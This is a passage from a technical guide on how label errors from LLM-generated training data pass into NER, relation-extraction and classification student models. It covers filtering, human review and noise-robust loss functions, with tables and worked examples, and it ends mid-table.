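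*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) defines random error as unsystematic variation, caused for example by ambiguous text or by sampling the model's output. Systematic error is a consistent, predictable deviation, such as always misclassifying a certain topic. The effect on a student model depends on whether the text predicts the error. A generator with fixed settings may mislabel a particular unusual sentence the same way every time, but if it labels similar sentences correctly, the mistake does no more harm than a random one.

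A student needs the correct label to be more common than any single wrong one. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) derives a condition of this kind for classification:

R(c, c) > R(c, c′) + margin, for every wrong class c′

Here R(c, c′) is the probability that an example of class c gets the label c′, and the margin depends on the number of classes and examples, among other things. If we ignore the margin, a generator that labels 40% of hospitals correctly, 30% as companies and 30% as cities is good enough, but one that labels 45% correctly and 55% as companies is not.

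A class can meet this condition and still contain a systematic error. If the generator labels most hospitals correctly but always labels veterinary hospitals as companies, a student that can tell veterinary hospitals from other hospitals will learn to make the same error.

### Why more data doesn't remove the generator's errors

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, split a student's expected error into two parts:

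Error = E[KL(P ‖ P̂)] ≈ KL(P ‖ P_S) + E[KL(P_S ‖ P̂)]

- P is the true distribution of labels for a given text.
- P_S is the distribution of the generator's labels for that text. The S stands for synthetic.
- P̂ is the distribution that the student has learned.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the second distribution predicts labels drawn from the first. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise.
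- E is the average over the different training sets that the generator could have produced.

The first term, KL(P ‖ P_S), is the generator's own error. It doesn't contain P̂, so neither more data nor a better student can reduce it, and a student that matched the generator perfectly would still have this error. The second term is the training error, the mismatch between the student and the generator, and it shrinks as the training set grows.

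This floor applies to the student's probabilities, not directly to its F1. Suppose the correct label for "Japan" in football reports is always organisation. If the generator labels it organisation 80% of the time, the first term is ln(1/0.8), or 0.22; at 10%, it is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. A student that outputs its most likely label would be right in the first case and wrong in the second. Random errors also raise the floor, but they lower F1 only slightly as long as the generator's most common label is correct.

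Lu and Smith also point out that generating the text as well as the labels adds a source of error, because invented text differs from real text. Their argument is a reason for projects with plenty of unlabelled text to label it instead of generating new text.

The experiments used text classification, not extraction. Two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, labelled up to 5,000 texts from each of four datasets. A RoBERTa student model then trained on each set of labels five times. The last three columns show the share of test predictions that were the same in all five runs.

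| Dataset | Macro-F1, human labels | Macro-F1, 3B labels | Macro-F1, 7B labels | Unchanged, human labels | Unchanged, 3B labels | Unchanged, 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 90.0% | 89.7% | 86.6% |
| Shop products | 96.2 | 66.6 | 92.9 | 95.2% | 70.1% | 69.4% |
| Party manifestos | 79.4 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 82.0% | 50.0% | 30.5% |
| Toxic tweets | 75.2 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 88.5% | 47.4% | 77.5% |

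Generated labels worked almost as well as human ones for deciding whether a film review was positive. They were much worse for deciding whether a sentence in the manifestos concerned the past, present or future. The larger generator didn't always produce the better student. On toxic tweets, its student scored nearly nine points lower than the smaller generator's.

The students were weakest on rare classes. On the manifestos, the student of the 7B model had an accuracy of 71.5% but a macro-F1 of only 60.6. In a manual check, Lu and Smith found that both the generators and the students did poorly on these classes.

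The predictions also varied between runs. With the 7B model's manifesto labels, fewer than a third stayed the same across all five. Lu and Smith suggest that small changes in the sample matter more where the generator's distribution is far from the true one, but say they haven't derived this rigorously. Another possibility is that inconsistent labels lead the student model to split its probability almost evenly between answers on many texts, so small differences in training change its prediction.

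Finally, students trained on generated labels stopped improving earlier as the training set grew. Lu and Smith used at most 5,000 texts, so their evidence for larger amounts is a plot from an earlier study of film reviews. The plateau fits the formula. ProgGen's NER students likewise gained little between 300 and 3,000 generated sentences.

Classification gives each text one label, so it has no equivalent of a missing mention. Both generators were also small even by 2025 standards. The size of these losses therefore doesn't carry over to extraction with current models.

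### What NER students inherit

In an August 2026 study, Merdjanovska and colleagues directly tested how label errors pass into trained NER models. For each of four datasets, they prompted a language model to label the test set, then trained one XLM-RoBERTa student on the language model's labels for the training set and another on clean labels. The table gives each model's F1 against the human test labels.

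| Dataset | Student, clean labels | Student, model labels | Prompting the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoiseBench | 94.8 | 84.4 | 83.5 |
| BC5CDR | 85.4 | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| OntoNotes | 82.0 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| Wikigold | 79.7 | 70.3 | 73.4 |

Students trained on the language model's labels scored about the same as the language model on NoiseBench and OntoNotes, and about three points lower on the other two datasets. The same student model scored 9 to 17 points higher when trained on clean labels, so its capacity wasn't the main limit. Part of this gap reflects annotation conventions, which a student can learn from human labels. The Wikigold test set has only 120 sentences, so small differences there mean little.

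The team also checked whether the language model had made an error at the same places in the test set as the students. It had for 79% of missed mentions and 81% of boundary errors, but only 63% of false positives and 55% of type errors. The students' omissions and boundary errors therefore seem to come largely from the language model, while many of their type errors do not. However, some mentions are hard for any model, so some of the overlap may have nothing to do with the training labels. The analysis doesn't show how often a student trained on clean labels fails at the same places.

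Boundary errors also occur in event extraction, where a system finds the word that signals an event, such as "married", and then its arguments, such as the two people. Geromel and Cimiano (2026), in *Improving LLM-based event extraction with annotation guidelines*, found that OpenAI's o3-mini had an F1 of at most 31.9 for arguments on one version of the ACE 2005 dataset. The F1 rose to as much as 72.1 when a span only had to lie inside the human one. The model usually found the right argument but marked too little of it. Adding generated argument labels to existing training data improved the students under this lenient scoring, which would make sense if they learned the right roles with the wrong boundaries.

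Labels with a higher F1 don't always produce a better student model. On OntoNotes, gpt-oss's labels from the basic prompt were about six F1 points better than Qwen3's, but XLM-RoBERTa students scored 60.8 when trained on gpt-oss's labels and 61.4 when trained on Qwen3's. The two sets of labels contained different mixtures of errors, though the study doesn't establish whether this explains the result.

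### Real errors and simulated ones

Researchers often corrupt clean labels at random to test how robust training is to label noise. In NoiseBench, Merdjanovska and colleagues compared such simulated errors with real ones on the same sentences, using an XLM-RoBERTa student.

The simulated label errors were of two kinds. Uniform noise replaces a label with any other label, chosen with equal probability. Matched noise copies the rates at which a real source confuses one label with another, but picks the affected tokens at random. For example, if GPT-3.5 labels a certain share of organisation tokens as locations, matched noise mislabels the same share of randomly chosen organisation tokens as locations.

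| Source of labels | Student F1, real errors | Student F1, matched noise | Student F1, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd, perfectly combined | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Distant supervision | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Crowd, majority vote | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| 16 automatic sources | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

With clean labels, the student scored 94.0. Uniform noise barely lowered its score, even when 47% of the labels were noisy, because the correct label remained the most common one for each kind of case. At a similar noise level, GPT-3.5's real errors lowered the score by 31.4 points.

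The last row allows a rough breakdown of that loss. Uniform noise accounts for 4.3 points. Matching GPT-3.5's confusions between classes adds 21.1 points to the loss, and placing the errors where GPT-3.5 made them adds another 6.0. Most of the loss therefore came from which classes GPT-3.5 confused, and a smaller part from its repeating errors on particular words or contexts. The breakdown is rough because the three noise shares differ slightly, from 45.6% to 47.3%.

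Real errors were harder than matched ones for five of the six sources. The exception was the group of 16 automatic sources, which counts as one of the six. For distant supervision, the matched labels produced a better student than the real ones, even though their noise share was higher (39.2% against 31.3%).

The errors in the distant supervision labels were mostly missing entities, and the student trained on them found only 14% of the miscellaneous entities in the test set, although nearly all those it marked were right. The student trained on GPT-3.5's labels found 98% of persons, 45% of organisations and 12% of miscellaneous entities. When trained on clean labels instead, it found 99%, 95% and 86%. An average F1 of 62.6 therefore hides how little the label errors affected persons and how badly they affected miscellaneous entities.

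The mix of error types also passed from the labels to the students. Missing mentions made up 65% of the errors in the distant supervision labels and 65% of the test set errors made by the student trained on them. Some confusions came entirely from the training labels. For example, students trained on noisy labels often tagged organisations as locations, but the student trained on clean labels didn't.

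Merdjanovska and colleagues also measured how quickly students learn the errors. They trained each student for 100 passes through the data and, after every pass, compared its output on the training sentences with both the noisy labels and the clean ones.

With matched noise, the student's output was closer to the clean labels during the early passes, because it learned the general pattern first and memorised the errors later. With real errors, its output was closer to the noisy labels from the beginning. The same happened in German, with a smaller student, and with a student that had no pretraining. By the end of training, every student reproduced its noisy labels almost perfectly.

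The team attributes this to patterns in real errors, which a student can learn like any other pattern. Stopping training before the student memorises the errors can therefore help only a little. The next section compares this approach with others.

### Missing facts in relation extraction

In relation extraction, the counterpart of a missing mention is an unannotated fact. *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* tested the effect of such omissions by training the same model on complete and incomplete labels. The researchers simulated the omissions instead of taking them from a generator's output. They deleted labels in one experiment and used a corpus with incomplete labels in the other.

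The deletion experiment used WebNLG, a dataset of short texts paired with triples. The researchers removed one random triple from every example that had at least two, which eliminated 28.1% of all triples. For the other experiment, they trained one student on DocRED and another on Re-DocRED, which labels the same documents more completely. All scores in the table are measured against the complete labels.

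| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, complete labels | 93.1 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| WebNLG, 28.1% of triples deleted | 91.4 | 73.9 | 81.7 |
| WebNLG, unlabelled text added | 93.1 | 73.0 | 81.4 |
| WebNLG, facts outside the schema added | 92.6 | 91.0 | 91.8 |
| Re-DocRED | 89.9 | 68.8 | 77.9 |
| DocRED | 94.9 | 29.6 | 45.1 |

Deleting the triples lowered recall from 93.0 to 73.9 and hardly changed precision. To check whether the student just had too few labels, the researchers restored all the triples and added an unrelated example's text, without its triples, to each text. Recall fell just as far, so the student was learning to omit facts because some facts in its training texts were unlabelled.

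The way the researchers chose the deletions probably explains why the errors did not cancel out, even though the deletions were random and 72% of the triples remained. A text with two facts always lost one, so each of its facts was missing half the time, and the correct label no longer had a majority. The student could also learn to generally return fewer facts than the text contains.

Recall fell even further in the second experiment, from 68.8 to 29.6. DocRED has 44% as many triples per training document as Re-DocRED, and the student trained on DocRED had 43% of the recall of the student trained on Re-DocRED. The researchers didn't control how DocRED's annotators chose which facts to label, so the similarity between these percentages doesn't prove that the omissions caused the whole loss.

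Precision alone would not have revealed the problem, because the DocRED student had the higher precision. A test set with the same missing labels would also have hidden much of it. Scored against DocRED's own incomplete labels, this student had a recall of 59.8 and an F1 of 63.4, and some of its correct triples counted as errors.

Facts outside the schema did little harm. The researchers had Llama 2 add details to the WebNLG texts and trained student models on five versions of the result. Recall fell by 2.0 points on average, perhaps partly because Llama 2 occasionally added a fact that the schema does cover, or because the texts were longer.

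Label-first generation could do more damage than the deletion experiment suggests. In the sample from code-davinci-002, which generated SynthIE's training texts, over 40% of the stated facts were unannotated. The facts a generator adds are also unlikely to be random. If it usually mentions a sports team's home city, even when the triples don't include it, the student will be trained on many unlabelled examples of that one relation.

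### When a student can outperform its generator

Student models sometimes score higher than the model that labelled their data. UniversalNER's students, for example, outscored GPT-3.5. This is possible when the label errors are random, because a student can learn the labelling model's most common answer for a kind of case and give it every time. People sometimes take such results as evidence that label errors don't matter much.

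*Transcendence* (2024) proves this for a simple case. An expert gives the correct answer with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks at random from all the possible answers. With four labels and ρ = 0.2, the correct label has a probability of 0.85 and each wrong one has 0.05. A student that learned these probabilities and always chose the most likely label, as NER models normally do, would make no errors, although the expert is wrong 15% of the time.

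Averaging also works across several sources if each source makes different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created simulated experts who were each right about a random part of a set of invented facts and wrong about the rest. They trained GPT-2 on texts by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. Each expert repeated the same errors in every text, but the errors were independent between experts, so the truth was usually the most common answer.

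Abreu and colleagues note that real people often share misconceptions, which a majority vote can't correct. Using a single generator creates a similar problem, because no other source can outvote its errors.

A student can correct some fixed errors too, as Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) show in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They assume that the generator labels more than half of each class correctly and that most wrongly labelled texts have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases. If the student treats similar texts alike, reproducing a wrong label means getting the neighbours wrong as well, so it fits the training data better by not reproducing the error.

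Whether a student model does better than the rule that labeled its training data depends on the student. In one example, a simple rule labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative. A student that only weighs individual words can copy the rule exactly and learn nothing more, but one that uses sentence embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together, does better than the rule.

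Neither argument helps with the hospitals that the generator never marks, because it labels them and every similar mention O. Lang and colleagues also show that students can do well on examples the generator left unlabelled, but a missed entity has the label O, so it doesn't count as unlabelled in this sense.

Some of NoiseBench's students scored higher than the labels they were trained on. GPT-3.5's labels had an F1 of 54.4, and the student trained on them scored 62.6, though the first figure comes from the training articles and the second from the test articles. In the 2026 study, an XLM-RoBERTa student trained on nearly the same labels scored only 57.6, so the size of the gain depends on the training setup. Even the student that scored 62.6 was more than 30 points below the one trained on clean labels.

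In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared three students with newer generators. The task was to find negated statements in radiology reports, such as "no evidence of dissection", which a system could otherwise extract as a finding of dissection. They trained the students on 4,200 reports and scored them on 12 alert terms, such as "fracture".

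| Source of labels | Generator's own F1 | BERT student | ALBERT student | Bio_ClinicalBERT student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.972 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.957 | 0.962 | 0.970 | 0.963 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.950 | 0.924 | 0.947 | 0.967 |
| People | – | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.984 |

All three of Gemma's students outperformed their generator, as did one of Qwen's, but none of GPT-5.3 Chat's did. The best student from each generator scored between 0.967 and 0.972, a much narrower range than the generators' own scores. Perhaps the students averaged out some of the weaker generators' inconsistent errors, but the study didn't test this.

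Every student still did worse than the same model trained on human labels. The average gap was about 0.042 with up to 840 training reports and about 0.022 with 1,260 or more. Lu and Smith's formula would predict a gap that narrows with more data but doesn't close.

Only some of the remaining errors came from the generator. The team reviewed 29 terms that ALBERT classified correctly after training on human labels but incorrectly after training on labels from GPT-5.3 Chat. GPT-5.3 Chat had made the same error on 13 of them, and the other 16 errors were ALBERT's own. The review covered only one pair of training runs.

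An overall score can also hide gains and losses on different labels. In *Efficient information extraction using LLMs and knowledge distillation*, a paper on health communication about HPV, a RoBERTa student had a lower F1 than its generator, Llama 3.1 70B (0.74 compared with 0.77), but did better on five of the labels.

Finally, a student can outperform its generator because the generator had an easier task when it made the training labels. *GLiNER-BioMed* reports that OpenBioLLM-70B had an F1 of 36.3 when it had to find and classify biomedical entities, but 78.6 when it was given the correct spans and only had to classify them. The pipeline therefore extracts noun phrases first and asks the model only for their types. The resulting labels are better than the model's direct answers, so a student trained on them can beat the model's score on the full task without correcting any of its errors.

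## Filtering wrong labels and training in spite of them

A project can deal with label noise before training, by removing or correcting doubtful labels, or during training, by giving them less weight. Both approaches work best on errors that look unusual. An error that the generator repeats on every similar case looks much like a correct label, so automatic methods often miss it.

It makes sense to run the cheap checks first, because each of them catches different errors.

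| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format and substring tests | Malformed output, names that aren't in the text | Wrong labels on words that are in the text |
| Agreement between runs, prompts or models | Labels that change from one attempt to the next | Errors that every attempt repeats |
| Entailment tests | Text that says more than its labels, labels that the text doesn't support | Subtle additions, facts that the text only implies |
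| Human review of a sample | Most errors in the sample | Errors outside the sample, though it estimates their number |

### Format and substring tests

Programs such as ProgGen's reject malformed output, unknown types and names that aren't in the text. Some generators can't produce malformed output. Lu and Smith, for example, restricted theirs to two tokens, a class number and an end marker. In extraction, a similar restriction can guarantee valid JSON but not correct labels.

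Simple rules can also catch output that is well formed but senseless. *DocIE@XLLM25* (2025), which generated annotated documents to use as examples in prompts, discarded annotations if the entity types were identical to the entities themselves, or if all the entities in a document had the same type. The second rule suits long documents better than single sentences, which often mention only people.

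The same team found that their model often swapped the subject and object of a relation, as in (Siemens, employer, Maria Lopez). Both names are in the text, so a substring test accepts this triple. The team had the model describe each triple in a sentence, then asked it whether the triple and the description matched. If they didn't, the team removed all of the document's triples with that relation.

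Removing a wrong label from training data but keeping its text can leave a fact unannotated, and such omissions lower a student model's recall. For example, if the text says that Maria Lopez works for Siemens, deleting an incorrect triple still leaves that fact without a label. In NER, the words of a deleted label are tagged O, so an entity with the wrong type becomes a missing mention. Discarding the whole sentence avoids this but also loses its correct labels. *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026) took this approach with Luxembourgish text, asking language models to answer 1 to keep a sentence or 0 to discard it.

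### Agreement between runs, prompts and models

Labels that a generator assigns with low confidence can change with the random seed or the examples in the prompt, so comparing several answers for the same input reveals them. *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025) combined five models on a labelling task. Their F1 was 0.938 on the examples where all five agreed, 0.756 where they gave two different labels, 0.684 where they gave three and 0.550 where they gave four.

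A project can choose how much agreement between labelling runs to require. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), which labelled texts for patterns of distorted thinking, kept only the labels that appeared in at least four of five runs, instead of the usual three.

Suppose the runs are independent, and a correct but difficult label appears in 70% of them and a wrong one in 30%. A threshold of three out of five keeps 84% of such correct labels and 16% of such wrong ones, while a threshold of four keeps 53% and 3%. The stricter threshold removes most of the remaining wrong labels, but also many correct ones, and in NER each correct label it removes becomes a missing mention. No threshold removes a wrong label that appears in every run.

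Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, used agreement to filter generated text for classification, such as choosing which department should handle a customer's message. Qwen3.8-27B wrote messages for a given answer. The same model was then given only the message and the options, and they kept the message only if the model chose the intended answer.

This removes messages that are unclear or don't fit their label, but not errors that the model makes in both passes. To estimate how many errors remained, Khan and Misri had a model from another family label 1,065 held-out messages that had passed the filter. It disagreed with the existing labels on 37 (3.5%). The second model may have been wrong in some of these cases, and both models may have given the same wrong label to other messages, so 3.5% is a rough estimate of the remaining noise.

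### Entailment tests

An entailment model predicts whether one text follows from another. For relation data, it can check whether the labeled triples follow from the text, which would mean that the text supports them. It can also check whether the text follows from the triples, which would mean that the labels are complete because the text contains no facts they leave out.

The triple (Maria Lopez, employer, Siemens) is a correct label for the text "Maria Lopez, a native of Seville, works for Siemens" because it follows from the text. The text doesn't follow from the triple, because the triple doesn't include where Lopez is from.

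*The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* used WebNLG to test two detectors for facts that a text adds to its source triples. The researchers paired each set of triples with one text that matched it and one that stated one to six extra facts. A detector had to accept the first text and reject the second.

The simpler detector uses a standard NER model to find the entities in the text and a second model to compare them with those in the triples, so that "A. Bean" can match "Alan Bean". It rejects the text if any entity has no match. It can't detect an extra fact about entities that are already in the triples, such as a second relation between the same two people.

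The other detector joins the triples into one sentence with "and", then uses an entailment model to check whether the text follows from it. If the model's label is "neutral" or "contradiction", the detector rejects the text.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity comparison | 85.3 | 82.3 | 83.8 |
| Entailment, RoBERTa | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| Entailment, DeBERTa | 90.1 | 94.4 | 92.2 |

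These scores treat clean texts as the positive class, so precision is the share of accepted texts that are clean, and recall is the share of clean texts that the detector accepts. The score for entity comparison may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose its similarity threshold using the same data on which they report the score.

An entailment model isn't given the schema, so it also rejects texts whose only additions are facts the schema doesn't cover. The same study found that such additions do little harm to a student model. Using the detector on text with many background details may therefore discard many usable examples.

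The opposite direction, from text to triples, has a different weakness, because entailment models can reject correct facts that the text only implies. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) applied an entailment model to triples that people had labelled as stated in the text, deducible from it, or wrong. For triples that Mistral Large 2 had extracted from one dataset, the entailment model accepted 97% of the stated facts, 39% of the deducible ones and 18% of the wrong ones. On another dataset, it accepted 85%, 17% and none.

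The entailment model rejects most deducible facts, such as a nationality that follows from the context. This is correct if the guidelines tell annotators to label only what the text states, but a project that also wants implied facts would lose most of those labels.

### What a filter leaves behind

The detectors' scores come from data in which half the texts were bad. A real dataset may contain far fewer bad texts, and the share of bad texts in the filtered data depends on their share before filtering.

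To work this out, we need the shares of clean and bad texts that the filter keeps, which we can calculate from the published scores. If the DeBERTa detector is given 100 clean and 100 bad texts, its recall of 94.35% means that it keeps 94.35 of the clean ones. Its precision of 90.05% means that clean texts make up 90.05% of everything it keeps, so it keeps 94.35 / 0.9005 = 104.8 texts in total, of which 10.4 are bad. It therefore keeps 94.4% of clean texts and 10.4% of bad ones. The same calculation for entity comparison gives 82.3% and 14.1%.

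Now suppose that 10% of a dataset is bad. By Bayes' rule, the share of bad texts among those that DeBERTa keeps is:

P(bad | kept) = (0.10 × 0.104) / (0.10 × 0.104 + 0.90 × 0.944) = 1.2%

The table shows the result for 1,000 texts.

| | No filter | Entity comparison | Entailment, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean texts kept | 900 | 740 | 849 |
| Bad texts kept | 100 | 14 | 10 |
| Bad share of the kept texts | 10% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
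| Clean texts discarded | 0 | 160 | 51 |

Both filters remove most of the bad texts, but clean texts make up nearly two thirds of what entity comparison discards and more than a third of what DeBERTa discards. If 40% of the texts were bad at the start, 6.9% of the texts DeBERTa keeps would be bad.

The calculation assumes that the filter's error rates on WebNLG also hold for the new data. They may well be higher there, because WebNLG's texts are short and a language model may add a fact less noticeably, for example with an adjective.

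The remaining errors are also unlikely to be random. Suppose the ten bad texts that pass the filter all mention a sports team's home city but lack the label for that relation, and only 15 of the kept texts mention a home city. The whole dataset is 98.8% clean, but two thirds of the examples for that relation train the student to leave it out. Label quality is therefore worth checking separately for each relation after filtering.

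### When discarding data is worth it

A filter always discards some good examples, so whether it helps depends on how harmful the errors are. Khan and Misri measured that harm by corrupting the labels of their 2,818 training messages in two ways. Random noise replaced a label with another option chosen at random. Confusable noise replaced it with one fixed alternative, the wrong option that models trained on clean labels ranked highest. They also estimated how many clean messages would give the same accuracy as each noisy set.

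| Training messages | Wrong labels | Student's accuracy | Equivalent clean messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,818 | None | 86.9% | 2,818 |
| 2,818 | 10%, random | 86.7% | – |
| 2,818 | 20%, random | 83.5% | about 1,100 |
| 2,818 | 20%, confusable | 79.4% | about 460 |
| 1,413 | None | 84.8% | 1,413 |
| 1,413 | 20%, random | 79.7% | about 480 |

Random errors in 10% of the labels made no measurable difference, so a filter that discards many clean examples to remove them would probably do more harm than good. With confusable errors in 20% of the labels, a filter that removed all the errors would be worthwhile even if it discarded half the dataset, since training on 1,413 clean messages gave an accuracy about five points higher than training on the full noisy set.

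Generated labels probably resemble confusable noise more than random noise, because language models tend to confuse similar classes. When the independent model's prediction differed from a held-out label, it matched the alternative used in the confusable noise about half the time.

These results come from classification, and each noisy set had only one training run. The same generator wrote the test messages, so the figures don't measure how well the students would handle real messages. The NoiseBench results for NER are consistent with these findings.

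### Estimating the remaining errors

After filtering, people can review a random sample to estimate how many labels are still wrong. If the error rate is around 10%, estimating it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about

1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² = 864 labels.

A margin of five points requires only 138 labels. These figures hold only if the labels are independent. Errors in the same document are often related, so a sample from a few long documents is less informative than one of the same size from many documents.

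The formula is also an approximation, and methods with a strict guarantee usually need more reviews. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 33,403 species labels from wildlife monitoring in Kenya. To estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, the usual approximation needed 1,481 reviews, even with the true variance supplied. Serfling's inequality, an older method with a guarantee, needed 4,154.

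Their own method needed a median of 603, because it learns where errors are likely as the review goes on. It divides the labels into groups, such as all the records of one species from one camera, and works as follows:

1. It predicts each group's error rate from the corrections so far.
2. It picks the next label mostly from groups that are large and have an uncertain error rate, but sometimes from the others.
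3. It gives more weight to corrections from rarely sampled groups, so that the uneven sampling doesn't bias the estimate.
4. It updates a range of plausible error rates, which stays valid whenever the reviewers decide to stop.

The method also needed fewer reviews than random sampling on CleanCoNLL, the corrected NER dataset. One competing method had a lower median number of reviews, but it reached the required precision within the budget in only three quarters of trials.

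A single error rate can hide the errors that matter most. In the Kenyan data, correcting the labels lowered the biodiversity score from 8.16 to 4.94, partly because a few wrong labels can add rare species that were never there. A review of extraction data should therefore report error rates for each type or relation, especially the rare ones.

Reviewers should also read the whole sentence. If they check only the entities that the generator marked, they can measure its precision but won't find the mentions it missed.

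### Sending doubtful labels to people

People can also correct labels, but a project that generates its data usually can't afford to have them check every label. Lu and Smith tested two ways of choosing which labels to replace with human ones. They used the same text classification tasks as their main experiment, with labels from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

One method selects labels by entropy, which measures how evenly the generator spreads its probability over the classes:

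H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Lu and Smith ranked the labels by the entropy of the generator's class probabilities and replaced the highest 5% or 25% with human labels. If the generator gives three classes probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.23 with natural logarithms. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10.

In the other method, Lu and Smith prompted the generator several times with different examples and replaced a label if the answers differed. The table gives the students' macro-F1.

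| Dataset | Generated labels | Replaced by entropy | Replaced by disagreement | All human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop products | 92.9 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| Party manifestos | 60.6 | 62.5 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| Toxic tweets | 56.5 | 61.4 | 74.1 | 75.2 |

Selection by entropy helped little on the manifestos and somewhat more on the tweets, but it lowered the score on the shop products by a point. It also reduced the share of predictions on the tweets that stayed the same across five training runs from 77% to 56%. Entropy can't find errors that the generator makes with confidence, and ProgGen's similar selection by token probability missed most of the wrong "director" labels.

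Selection by disagreement came within about 1.5 points of all-human labels on every dataset in the table. On the manifestos, the share of unchanged predictions rose from 30% to 82%. But the method needs several generator calls per text, which Lu and Smith say can defeat the purpose of saving money.

They also don't report how many labels the disagreement method replaced. A small generator may change its answer on a large share of difficult texts, so this student may have had many more human labels than the one in the entropy experiment. The results therefore don't show that disagreement finds errors better than entropy does with the same number of human labels.

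A model can take over the correction step, as in Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*. They used DeepSeek-V3 to label 2,000 sentences for NER in each of five specialist fields. They scored each sentence by the average log-probability of the tokens in its marked entities, then tried three ways of improving the least confident half:

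- Two more attempts with different sampling and example orders, followed by a majority vote.
- A request to review and revise the labels.
- Three separate requests, one each for false positives, missing entities and wrong types.

The three separate requests produced the best student model. However, the confidence score covers only the entities that the model marked. If the model confidently labels "Siemens" but misses "Munich", the sentence gets a high score and probably isn't reviewed. A sentence with no marked entities gets no score. The model may therefore never be asked to look for missing entities in many of the sentences that have them.

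### Masking doubtful labels during training

Noise-robust training keeps the noisy dataset but reduces the influence of doubtful labels on the student. Normally, the less probability the student assigns to a token's label, the more that token adds to the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises.

In August 2026, Merdjanovska and colleagues published a loss function for NER that leaves doubtful tokens out. It multiplies each token's usual loss ℓ by a weight of 0 or 1:

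Loss = (1/N) × Σ wᵢ × ℓ(student's output for token i, label of token i)

- wᵢ = 1 if the student's prediction matches the label.
- wᵢ = 1 if they differ and the student's confidence is above a threshold τ.
- wᵢ = 0 if they differ and the student's confidence is τ or lower.

N is the number of tokens, and the confidence is the probability that the student gives its own prediction. Training works like this:

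1. For the first 150 steps, the student trains normally, so that its predictions have some value.
2. From then on, the method compares the student's prediction for each token with the label.
3. It sorts the disagreements into two groups. In the "missing" group, the label is O but the student predicts an entity. In the "entity" group, the label is an entity but the student predicts something else.
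4. It masks the low-confidence disagreements in the chosen group. The starting threshold is 0.4 for the missing group and 0.85 for the entity group.
5. After the first, third and sixth of ten passes through the data, it sets a new threshold by fitting two Beta distributions to the group's confidence scores.

A Beta distribution describes values between 0 and 1. The method assumes that the distribution with lower confidence represents wrong labels and the other represents correct ones. In the paper's formula, τ is the point where a token is equally likely to belong to either. In the experiments, the team used a cutoff of 0.3 for this probability instead of 0.5.

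Suppose the generator made two errors when it labelled "Maria Lopez joined Siemens in Munich in March". It missed Munich and marked March as a location. The table uses invented probabilities to show what happens to three of the tokens at the starting thresholds.

| Token | Label | Student's prediction | Confidence | Probability of the label | Usual loss | Weight, missing variant | Weight, entity variant |
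|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | B-ORG | B-ORG | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Munich | O | B-LOC | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0 | 1 |
| March | B-LOC | O | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1 | 0 |

Siemens always counts toward the loss, because the student agrees with the label. The missing variant leaves out Munich, since 0.35 is below 0.4, which lowers the average loss from 1.11 to 0.71. The wrong O on Munich no longer affects the student, but the wrong label on March still does. The entity variant leaves out March, since 0.70 is below 0.85, and keeps Munich.

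If the student had been 90% sure that Munich was a location, the token would have stayed in the loss. The method assumes that when the student confidently disagrees with a label, the label is usually correct. The team says it can't guarantee this, and confident disagreement may seem like good evidence that the label is wrong.

The paper's general formula gives a weight of 0 to every disagreement outside the chosen group, but the table assumes that these tokens keep a weight of 1. This assumption fits the team's report that masking both groups removes more than twice as many tokens as the two single variants combined.

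In the entity variant, a student that predicts O for every token disagrees with every entity label, so the method could mask all of those labels and the student would never learn to find entities. The team therefore applies the mask only if the student predicts a minimum number of entity tokens.

Resetting the threshold during training also makes sense, because label noise affects confidence. In Khan and Misri's experiment, the average confidence of students trained on clean labels was about 7 points above their accuracy. For students trained on noisy labels, it was 5 to 24 points below, though Khan and Misri had also calibrated these students on noisy labels. The same threshold could therefore mask very different shares of tokens at different noise levels.

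### How much masking helps

Merdjanovska and colleagues tested the losses on the LLM-labelled datasets described earlier. The table gives the F1 of a small student, DistilBERT, averaged over three sets of labels per dataset. The best result with noisy labels is in bold.

| Dataset | Plain training | All disagreements | Missing variant | Entity variant | False positives only | Clean labels |
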